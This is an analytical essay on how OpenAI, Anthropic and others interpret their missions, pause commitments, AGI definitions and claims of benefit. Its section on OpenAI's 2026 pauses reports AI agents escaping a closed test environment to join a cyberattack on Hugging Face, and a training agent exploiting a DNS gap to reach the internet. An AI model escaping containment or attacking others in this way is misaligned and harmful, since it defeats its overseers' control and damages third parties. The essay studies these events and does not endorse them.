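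For several years OpenAI treated the clause as a real safeguard. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) listed it, along with the cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome. Hedley and colleagues note that Altman also claimed nonprofit control made it possible for OpenAI to stop competing and help someone else. In their 2025 letter, they listed the promise's future as unknown and asked the attorneys general to find out whether the restructured company would renew it.

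OpenAI has never announced that it was invoking the clause, but outsiders have tried to invoke it on OpenAI's behalf. Feedbagel's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* summarises an essay whose author thinks Anthropic already fits the description because of its safety-focused culture and its method of training models on written principles. The author concludes that OpenAI should give up the race. Altman's forecast gives this argument some support. He predicted in January 2025 that somebody would probably develop AGI during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029. If he was right, the two-year window opens around the start of 2027. But the argument works only if OpenAI accepts Anthropic's account of itself, which it is not obliged to do.

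Altman left the clause out of the 2026 principles and wrote only that OpenAI expects to need periods of work with governments and rivals on serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". This is an expectation rather than a commitment like the Charter's, and he didn't say what would trigger such a period. It also assumes that OpenAI will eventually proceed, whereas the Charter might have required it to let someone else build AGI.

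The newer language is better in one respect, because OpenAI could act on it while ahead of all its rivals, without first finding one worthy of help. The Charter's promise does not cover dangers that appear inside the leading laboratory, and OpenAI met dangers of that kind in the summer of 2026.

### Anthropic's case for being at the frontier

Anthropic's mission, to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", leaves less room for argument about whether to build, but it doesn't specify how fast or on what conditions. Anthropic justifies taking part with a version of the racing argument. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, published in January 2026, it calls its position a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic had also argued, in its March 2023 essay *Core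 Views on AI Safety*, that some safety problems show up only in large models and a laboratory without such models cannot study them. Both arguments support being near the front, but neither strictly requires Anthropic to be first.

In the same essay, Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude by the spring of 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the next March. One can take this as proof that restraint was possible, or that it delayed release by less than a year.

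Anthropic formally committed itself to restraint in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined a series of safety levels, each with security and deployment measures for models above a certain capability. If Anthropic's models were about to become more capable than its existing measures allowed, it would pause training until the required measures were in place. Similar thresholds became common, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found them in the policies of nine developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Anthropic's first version stood out because its promise to pause did not depend on what competitors were doing.

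That changed in two steps. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In the third version, from February 2026, it dropped the general promise to pause on its own. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and promised to publish safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. It kept a commitment to delay development if it believed both that it was leading and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

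Anthropic gave several reasons. Tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic had hoped governments would follow with rules of their own, but they had not. A single company probably could not carry out some measures for the highest levels. The main reason was that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful set the pace, and those that paused lose their ability to do research at the frontier.

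This is the racing argument again, now used against a promise that was meant to limit racing. A pause may indeed protect nobody if it only gives the lead to someone worse, and it is better for a company that has stopped believing in a promise to withdraw it openly than to break it later. But a promise to pause matters most when a developer has a lot to lose by pausing, which is mainly when rivals are close. Anthropic removed the promise for roughly those circumstances. Other developers can now cite Anthropic as one more competitor that won't stop alone.

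OpenAI promised in the Charter to stop if a suitable rival was ahead, whereas Anthropic promises to delay if it is ahead itself. In a close race, each could plausibly say its condition had not been met.

Both companies have since put more emphasis on restraint by all developers at once. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman and Musk quickly agreed with him. The call follows from the reason Anthropic gave in February for dropping its unilateral promise. If the problem with pausing alone is that rivals press on, a slowdown by all of them removes it.

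Agreeing to a slower pace falls well short of agreeing to a pause. 李's Chinese news report, *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*, says Altman explained two days later that pacing meant moving more slowly than the technology allows, not stopping progress. The report also cites talks among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google about a standards body. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) observed that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

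### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI did hold back on its own twice that year. In July, thousands of its AI agents escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered this on July 20 and paused some training for two weeks from late July (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*).

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. Under that policy, a model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. This rule could therefore explain the slowdown as well as the attack could. The attack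 is the more likely cause of the two-week pause, because OpenAI did not conclude that Astra might be at the Critical level until August 7, when the pause was well advanced. The rule better explains why OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, on August 18, until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

The second pause followed another escape. On September 20 an agent in training, which was supposed to have no access to the live internet, found a gap in the system that translates web addresses and used it to send queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying, "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the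 live internet". A safety case is a structured argument that work is safe enough to continue. OpenAI said it would resume once it had confirmed the repair and attacked its own system to look for other weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) also gives its length as eleven days.

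OpenAI's explanations for pausing point to the incidents rather than the mission. Its August post quoted the mission once, to say why alignment research matters, and did not offer it as the reason for pausing. In September, its stated reason was a hole in a network, and its main condition for starting again was closing it. On September 21, the day after the second escape, OpenAI cited the mission as a reason to build. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists three goals that serve the mission, and the first is to get through the next period of progress "by building an automated AI researcher" and working with it on alignment.

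The pauses are poor evidence that the mission restrains OpenAI, because an AI company with no mission would probably have paused too. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company and affected government websites in the United States and Australia, and any firm in that position has to think about lawyers, customers and regulators.

They are still some evidence, though. OpenAI accepted what it called "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimated that the new monitoring would use about a fifth as much computing power as what it monitored. It also kept its largest run on hold in August, which went beyond repairing the fault that had let the agents out. The mission may also have had an indirect effect through the safety policy and the safety cases, which people wrote before the incidents, presumably with the mission in mind. That is plausible but hard to test, since a company worried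 only about liability might have written much the same rules.

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop without its rivals agreeing to do the same. OpenAI did so twice in three months, and on September 23, between the second escape and its disclosure, Altman told the United Nations Security Council that the company would slow down (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). But short pauses sacrifice less than long ones, and eleven days is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop for a year.

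By the end of September, OpenAI was proposing to make the practice a general requirement. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. On November 30, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company's core belief is that AI should empower people and leave them in control. They gave this belief as their reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people.

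## "AGI": who decides what counts

Several obligations depended on whether AGI had arrived or was close. The stop-and-assist clause applies when a rival comes close to building it. Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI since 2019, had a licence to OpenAI's technology that excluded AGI. *OpenAI confirms plans to become a for-profit company* (Hays, 2024) reports that, under OpenAI's structure at the time, investors would not have shared in the gains from AGI either. Whoever could declare that AGI existed therefore controlled when these terms took effect, and the Charter's definition left them a lot of room for interpretation.

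### One model, two honest judges

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Brockman, by then OpenAI's president, told reporters he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that "AGI has arrived". Neither man specified a definition or a test, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

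The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge both apply this definition to Astra in good faith and agree on every test result.

The results are uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer. AGI Society also lists 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These percentages do not show whether Astra outperforms humans, because that depends on how people would score on the same tasks. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark, which measures economically valuable work, is much more relevant, but OpenAI left it out of the launch materials, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes.

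Even with that number, the judges could disagree about "highly autonomous". In OpenAI's demonstration, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while it ran errands such as booking a tennis court. The lenient judge would accept this because nobody guided Astra step by step, but the strict judge wants a system that needs no supervision. Brockman accepted in an interview that companies would still need guardrails and oversight for such systems (卜, in *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”*).

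"Outperform" is no easier to interpret. Ben Goertzel, a pioneer of AGI research, said that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, but does it faster (Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). The lenient judge counts speed, since employers pay for it, while the strict judge requires better work. They may also be comparing Astra with different people. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but the median person is a lower bar than a professional.

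The hardest phrase to interpret is "most economically valuable work". Imagine an economy in which 40 of every 100 workers have desk jobs and earn 60% of all wages, while the other 60 build houses, nurse patients and drive lorries. A system that beats every desk worker but can't do physical work outperforms humans at most work if the judge counts wages, but at less than half if the judge counts workers. If the system then made desk work very cheap, desk work would account for a smaller share of wages, and the same system might no longer qualify.

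The judges also have to decide which models and software to assess. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It said an internal model stronger than Astra had generated the proof, which Astra had then formalised and checked. The Charter defines AGI as "systems", so the lenient judge can count the work of both models, but someone assessing Astra alone can count only Astra's part. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, and it is debatable whether that software is part of Astra.

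Better tests would settle some of this. They would not settle whether to count wages or workers, which is a choice about what matters.

### Who could declare AGI to Microsoft

In 2019 OpenAI planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them, according to an announcement that Willison quotes. The licence excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when that exclusion applied. Holmes, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *OpenAI and Microsoft Duel Over AGI in High-Stakes Negotiation* that Microsoft had access to the technology through 2030 unless the board decided that the technology could outsmart humans.

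This arrangement suited the mission, because it left AGI with a charity that had promised to benefit humanity. It also gave the board a motive to conclude early that AGI had arrived, since declaring it would have freed OpenAI from a powerful partner.

A 2023 agreement appears to have narrowed the board's discretion. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage Willison quotes, that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so it is unclear how this threshold fit with the board's right to decide. Presumably the board would still have declared AGI, but it would have needed a financial case for doing so.

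The threshold makes sense as protection for investors, who would lose their claim on the technology only once it could pay them in full. It is a strange measure of intelligence, because a fairly ordinary system might pass with a billion paying customers, and a brilliant one might fail if equally brilliant rivals kept prices down. The threshold also concerned what a system *could* earn, so applying it meant agreeing on a forecast. OpenAI kept the Charter's definition for its mission, so from 2023 AGI could in principle have arrived under the mission but not under the contract.

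In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by the company. OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, a change described in TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified*. But OpenAI still had to make the declaration first, and the announcement gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start the process. OpenAI did not say who would choose the experts or which definition they would use.

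Less now depended on the verdict, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. The charity had therefore given up the power to keep AGI from Microsoft before the panel could rule on anything. A verified declaration would still have had these effects:

- OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft.
- Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights.
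- Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which were due to end by 2030 anyway.

In February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract again. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, and Willison inferred that the AGI clause was gone. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports its removal.

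The April announcement doesn't mention research methods either, so the unpublished text might still contain some condition about AGI, but Brockman's remarks in September make that unlikely. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

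The amendment removed everyone's power to decide whether AGI has been reached. OpenAI can no longer end its payments by declaring AGI, and the panel lost its role six months after the companies agreed to create it. Microsoft gave up exclusivity but no longer has to worry about anyone deciding that AGI has been reached.

OpenAI now has almost nothing to lose by declaring AGI. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term with no downside for whoever uses it, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* cites a planned stock listing as the commercial context for Brockman's "AGI era". The timing suggests a commercial motive, but Astra was also a large advance, and Brockman may have said what he believed. Under the earlier contracts, though, he could hardly have said it so casually as OpenAI's president.

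### A mission without a finishing line

OpenAI had loosened the link between its mission and any particular AGI before it removed the term from the contract. In its December 2024 post on corporate structure, OpenAI called its mission "a continuous objective rather than just building any single system". A footnote in the post defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system", in the singular. The two descriptions are consistent if OpenAI expects a series of such systems and a duty to make each one beneficial.

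This reading is reasonable because the capabilities arrived gradually. In the interview that 卜 summarises, Brockman said the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. If OpenAI's president can't say which of three models it is, a duty that begins on the day AGI arrives has no clear beginning. Other experts differ by years on when AGI arrives. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need the whole internet to learn.

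Waiting until people agree that AGI exists would also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, before Brockman's announcement and while people still disagreed. A mission that took effect only once AGI existed might not have covered those agents.

But OpenAI can never finish a continuous mission, so it will always have a reason to raise more money, whereas an organisation set up to bring one system safely into the world might eventually hand it over and close. The December post argues that OpenAI has to become "an enduring company", and Hays read the sentence about a continuous objective as leaving open the possibility of further changes of structure.

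The stop-and-assist clause also becomes very hard to apply. If AGI is a gradual process, nobody can say a rival is two years from reaching it. If OpenAI has already built AGI, as Brockman believes, then no rival can come close to building it "before we do", and on a literal reading the promise no longer applies. Either way, OpenAI would be free of the clause without withdrawing it.

Critics can object that nobody could ever show that OpenAI had failed at a continuous mission, because OpenAI can treat any disappointing result as a stage on the way to a better one. If AGI were a single event, people could ask some years later whether it had benefited everyone.

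The objection applies to OpenAI's mission as it stands, but not to continuous aims in general. A central bank's inflation target has no end date, yet the public can tell when the bank misses it, because the target is a number and inflation figures come out regularly. OpenAI could similarly set a minimum share of the world's people who should have access to its best models, or a maximum number of serious incidents a year. In its December post, OpenAI reported that more than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them for free, but it didn't specify what number would have counted as failure.

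OpenAI has set itself one goal with a deadline, to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless then make it the linchpin* reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, would "define what that means" when the time came, instead of trying to "satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI". The deadline is an improvement, but OpenAI would still decide what counts as meeting the goal. The goal also concerns capability, so OpenAI could reach it without benefiting anyone outside the company.

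### Academic criticism of AGI as a goal

Some researchers would prefer to abandon AGI as a goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) identify six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. One is an "illusion of consensus", in which people who use the same word wrongly assume they want the same thing. Another is a "goal lottery", in which incentives or luck lead a field to adopt a goal without enough scientific or social merit. Their example is OpenAI's definition of AGI, which they think reduces complex questions about AI's purpose to economic value. They also describe "generality debt", the habit of relying on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for.

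On power, they argue that developers define intelligence in whatever way suits their benchmarks or sales, while still profiting from the word's good reputation. They cite a United Nations advisory body's warning that confusion between hype and reality can favour major AI companies over policymakers, civil society and the public.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes a similar argument about money. "Deep hype" is a promise set so far in the future that nobody can check it now, which keeps investment and attention coming. Promoters can also revise a vague promise after a disappointment, while failure is much harder to recover from when they have promised something as specific as insulin. The analysis relies on statements and documents from AGI's leading advocates, which are good evidence of how they talk but weaker evidence of why investors paid.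 The paper's claim that AGI is not technically feasible also looks weaker now.

The best replies come from people Musser interviewed, although they were not answering these papers. Goertzel recalled that in the 1990s people thought anyone who talked about building thinking machines was "a nutcase". The researchers who took up the term were therefore hardly doing it for easy money, though this is little evidence of who benefits from it today. Agüera y Arcas gives a more substantial reply, which separates generality from the level of intelligence. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. If he is right, AGI refers to a real property, and researchers could use the term carefully instead of giving it up. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede part of this. They accept that disagreement over a contested term can be useful,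 and they credit some advocates of AGI with examining it openly.

The Microsoft contract partly supports the critics. Two companies privately agreed on a meaning for AGI, and by The Information's account that meaning was tied to investors' returns. But the contract also shows that vagueness stops being useful to companies when billions of dollars depend on the definition. Microsoft and OpenAI moved from a judgement about AGI to a profit threshold, then to a panel of experts, and finally to fixed dates.

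Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would replace the goal of AGI with several specific goals. If the field needs a single goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This is close to OpenAI's mission with AGI removed, and it is at least as hard to define.

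## "Benefits all of humanity": products, profits and distribution

OpenAI has at least as much freedom in interpreting "benefits" as it does in interpreting "AGI". Since 2015 the company has counted five different things as benefits to humanity, and each has supported a different decision.

| What counts as a benefit | A decision it supported |
|---|---|
| Open publication | The 2015 promise to publish research and share patents |
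| Harm avoided | Withholding the GPT-2 model in 2019 |
| Wide access through products | Offering ChatGPT free, and later showing advertisements in it |
| Money for charity | The OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment |
| New science | Spending part of that money on curing diseases |

OpenAI's first paid product, launched in 2020, is hard to place in the table because the company defended it at the time mainly as a way to pay for the mission, and only later as a benefit in itself.

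### Openness and its reversal

OpenAI at first publicly treated open research as part of building value for everyone. But in a 2016 email, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from "the fruits of AI", and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued, as proof that he had never thought the mission required giving AGI away.

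The body of OpenAI's post leaves out the end of Sutskever's sentence. VentureBeat quotes it in full, including his remark that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The email supports OpenAI's point about Musk and also suggests that at least one founder valued openness partly because it attracted staff.

OpenAI made its first well-known exception to open publishing for safety reasons. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company would not release the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, because people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead. It cited the Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce publishing, and said it was not sure the decision was right. Other researchers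 could reproduce the model, but OpenAI hoped the delay would give the field time to discuss what to publish. In May 2019 it released a somewhat larger version and shared the largest ones with selected partners.

Howard (2019) reports in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academic language researchers reacted mostly badly and that some accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Altman now agrees that the worry was misplaced, but he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing stronger systems in steps and learning from how people use them. His hindsight doesn't make the original decision unreasonable, since OpenAI had to judge the risk before anyone had seen what people would do with such a model.

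OpenAI gave a different reason for secrecy with GPT-4 in March 2023. It disclosed nothing about the contents of the training data, and Sutskever told Fortune (2023) that this was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would matter more later, when models could easily do great harm. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), recorded around the same time, he accepted that openness stops the builders of AI from concentrating power and said that current models were not that capable, but he thought it would be irresponsible to open up powerful future models.

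The OpenAI Charter's reasons for publishing less did not include stopping rivals from copying a product. OpenAI can still connect commercial secrecy to its mission, but only by arguing that its own commercial success benefits humanity. OpenAI's move away from openness is also incomplete, since Altman wrote in 2025 that the company wanted to open-source "very capable models".

### From funding the mission to fulfilling it

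In July 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion, OpenAI (2019) wrote that a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". It planned to license its technology instead. Less than a year later, OpenAI (2020) launched a product, a paid service that let customers send text to its GPT-3 models and receive text back.

OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to the models instead of releasing them. The revenue would pay for research, safety and policy work. Small businesses could use models that were too expensive for them to run themselves. OpenAI could also cut off customers who misused the service, whereas nobody can recall a model once it is public. OpenAI said it was selling products at all because they were one way to get "enough funding to succeed", and because it would learn about safety by watching real customers.

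OpenAI had built this product to show investors some revenue, but by December 2024 the company was counting it among the mission's benefits. If products only fund the mission, they should be judged by what OpenAI does with the money, but if they are themselves the benefit, every new user counts as progress and commercial growth becomes difficult to distinguish from the mission.

In *GPT-4o*, Altman explained in 2024 that the founders had expected to create AI and use it to produce benefits themselves, but it now looked as though other people would do that with OpenAI's tools. There is a good argument for this newer view. A laboratory can't know what billions of people need, and many of them can work it out for themselves if the tools are cheap. OpenAI's 2024 post about Musk gives the example of Digital Green, which used its models to make farming advice in Kenya and India 100 times cheaper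 to provide. OpenAI sells the models and chose this success story itself, but it is the right kind of evidence because it concerns what happened to people rather than how many signed up. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, Altman called ChatGPT one of the most direct fulfilments of the mission he could imagine.

In the 2024 post, Altman was also proud that the free version came "without ads or anything like that". Twenty months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced that adults in the United States would soon see ads in the free and $8-a-month versions. OpenAI said its pursuit of advertising was "always in support of" the mission, because ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, made the same point in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business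 Model’* (2026), saying that the mission was "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay".

Ads pay for things that people could not otherwise afford, as they long have for television. OpenAI also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it would not sell users' data to advertisers. Marketing Dive doubted that this would be enough, since users may lose trust in the answers if they merely suspect such influence. The word "always" is the weak point in OpenAI's explanation, because some ads will raise money without widening anyone's access, and OpenAI has not said how it would recognise those ads or what it would do about them. In a later post on the growth of its advertising business, OpenAI still described its focus as expanding access, while reporting that one online shop had earned three times what it spent on ads.

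### What would count against the commercial reading

OpenAI's large purchases of computing power are no evidence that it is pursuing "universal prosperity", as Altman's 2026 principles claim, because a company that simply expected demand to grow would buy the same computers.

Altman does offer an argument that connects the two. More infrastructure and better technology should make AI much cheaper, cheap AI should reach everyone, and people who have it should find ways to improve their lives. OpenAI was already limiting use in 2025 because it could not meet demand. Each step could turn out to be false, and the following findings would count against the claim:

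- New computing power goes mainly to OpenAI's own research or its best-paying customers, while free users get no more than before.
- OpenAI's costs fall a long way but its prices don't.
- Independent studies compare similar people with and without access and find that access makes little difference to their health, income or education.
- People who don't use AI lose more, through lost work or higher electricity bills, than users gain.
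- OpenAI learns that a profitable product leaves its users worse off and keeps selling it unchanged.

One such finding would not refute the whole claim, but several together would make it hard to believe. OpenAI's published figures don't test for any of them. The 300 million weekly users it reported in 2024 show that people wanted ChatGPT, which is some evidence of benefit, though people also want things that are bad for them. OpenAI (2026) adds in its policy agenda that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over it, "mirroring the broader global workforce". But the great majority of the world's workers earn far less than $100,000, and the comparison would hold even if 40% of users came from the small minority who earn more.

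The losses are easier to check. A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that underserved communities, which OpenAI promises will benefit from AI infrastructure, are the most directly harmed by data centres. In its policy agenda, OpenAI commits to covering its own energy costs so that its operations don't raise electricity prices. Anyone with data on local electricity prices could test that promise, although they would have to separate OpenAI's effect from other influences on prices.

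### Did profit displace equality?

*Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025) argues that commercial goals pushed aside egalitarian ones at OpenAI. In its account, the egalitarian mission and nonprofit status helped OpenAI recruit leading researchers, but most of the people who objected to the later shift left or lost their positions. The paper points to the for-profit arm created in 2019, whose investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and to the events of November 2023, when the board removed Altman and then reinstated him after 91% of the staff threatened to leave. By late 2024, nine of eleven founders had stepped down or gone on extended leave. The paper concludes that OpenAI's egalitarian and for-profit goals appear incompatible.

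Sutskever's email supports the part about recruitment. The rest depends largely on press reports and opinion articles, and the departures are hard to interpret. People leave companies for many reasons, and Sutskever later founded another AI company that raised $1 billion, so he is unlikely to have objected to investors as such. The paper also counts safety among OpenAI's egalitarian goals, though a company could build a very safe system and sell it only to the rich.

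The paper's other case is Google, where the researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs after a dispute over a paper critical of language models. Google was a for-profit company throughout, so this case can show a conflict between profit and criticism, but not that commercial pressure changed an egalitarian organisation. Establishing incompatibility would require comparing similar laboratories that did and did not take investors' money. Feldman and colleagues also thought OpenAI's full conversion to a for-profit company was nearly certain, but in May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Their evidence shows a serious conflict at OpenAI and makes profit a plausible but unproven explanation.

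Feldman and colleagues do raise a problem that OpenAI's accounts of its benefits leave out: developers train models on the work of writers and artists, often without their consent or any compensation. They would prefer models trained on material that people volunteer, as they do for Wikipedia, but concede that gathering enough data and computing power would be hard.

### The Foundation's $25 billion

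The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in the company, so OpenAI can argue that commercial success pays for charity. In October 2025, the Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society against the risks of AI. If the mission is judged by charity, even a product that did nothing for its users would serve it, provided its profits helped pay for charitable work.

WTOP noted that the $25 billion commitment had no time frame. In March 2026, board chair Taylor (2026) wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year. At $1 billion a year, the commitment would take 25 years to meet, or longer, because the $1 billion also covers jobs and community programmes outside the original commitment. But a new foundation has to hire people and find projects, so its first year is a poor guide to its later spending.

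The Foundation's choice of projects is better evidence of how it interprets its mission. Taylor lists Alzheimer's research, open health data, and work on deadly diseases that receive too little funding. A new treatment can help people who have never used ChatGPT, and open data can help scientists who don't work with OpenAI. By September 2026, the Foundation was also presenting a project on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, who are unlikely to be profitable customers.

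Other money will go to biosecurity, independent tests of AI models, and the effects of AI on children and jobs. This spending is worthwhile, but its benefit is in preventing or repairing harm, some of which may come from OpenAI's own products. Listing both the products and this spending as benefits, without subtracting any harm the products cause, would be double counting.

### What "all" requires

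Suppose humanity consists of three groups of equal size, and a developer can choose among three policies. The numbers are invented and show how much each group gains.

| Policy | Group A | Group B | Group C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Q | 30 | 2 | 1 | 33 |
| R | 60 | 5 | −2 | 63 |

If "benefits all of humanity" means the largest total benefit, R is the best option, although it leaves a third of humanity worse off. If it means the largest total that leaves every group better off, Q is best. If it means the best result for the worst-off group, P is best, although its total is less than a fifth of R's.

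Much of this disagreement disappears if the winners share their gains. Under R, group A could give 6 of its 60 to group C, so that the groups gained 54, 5 and 4. The total would still be 63, every group would gain, and the worst-off group would do as well as under P. Real transfers lose some of their value, but R produces so much more that group A could make up for large losses. However, group C benefits only if the transfer actually happens.

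OpenAI has proposed several ways to share the benefits of AI. In 2023 it described the cap on investors' returns as partly a way to share benefits with society, but it gave up the cap in 2025. The Foundation's grants are another way. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers governments ideas for sharing prosperity, including a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. Tech Policy Press calls the fund's proposed mechanisms vague. A company can't create such a fund alone, so part of OpenAI's promise to humanity depends on legislatures.

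OpenAI's own statements point to all three policies. Until the 2024 return, the tax filings that Gioino lists promised benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible", and "evenly" fits P best. In June 2026, OpenAI again promised to spread benefits "as widely as possible", but dropped "evenly". It also wanted everyone to have "an opportunity for a meaningful share", which is close to Q but weaker, since people can have an opportunity and gain nothing. Altman expects the good to outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude" and AI to be hugely beneficial "on the whole", which is compatible with R. His 2026 principles call for "egalitarian principles" in making key decisions about AI, not in dividing its gains.

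The other developers' missions are even less specific about how benefits should be distributed. Anthropic's "long-term benefit of humanity" and Google DeepMind's "benefit humanity" describe humanity as a single beneficiary, which most naturally suggests a large total benefit but doesn't rule out other readings. xAI's mission mentions no beneficiary.

### Democracies first, export limits and defence contracts

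Altman's 2025 letter uses "democratic AI" to mean AI in the hands of everyone, which includes all of humanity. It also uses the term for one side of a conflict, in his wish that "democratic AI wins over authoritarian AI". In another post about Musk, OpenAI wrote that the United States must remain the global leader in AI, and in the next sentence mentioned its mission for all of humanity.

These aims are compatible if an authoritarian government with the best AI would use it to control its own people and threaten others. A democratic lead might then protect everyone, including people who live under such governments. The argument also depends on the leading democracies eventually sharing the technology and not abusing their lead. In his letter, Altman doesn't say when or how the technology would be shared with people under authoritarian governments. Without a plan for that, the benefits could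 easily stay within the democracies.

Some of OpenAI's proposals for sharing are narrower still. *OpenAI lays out policy roadmap for US midterm elections* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company suggested free access to basic AI tools and a national tracker of productivity gains. A national focus is natural when addressing candidates for national office, but Americans make up only about 4% of the world's population, and a wealth fund for "every citizen" would presumably pay citizens of the country that set it up.

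Export limits, such as American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China, exclude people based on where they live. Supporters fear that the chips would end up in weapons or surveillance systems. Critics can reply that the limits also slow down hospitals and universities. A developer that supports the limits can still claim to serve all of humanity, but it has to argue that the people cut off gain more in safety than they lose in access, and those people have no say in the decision.

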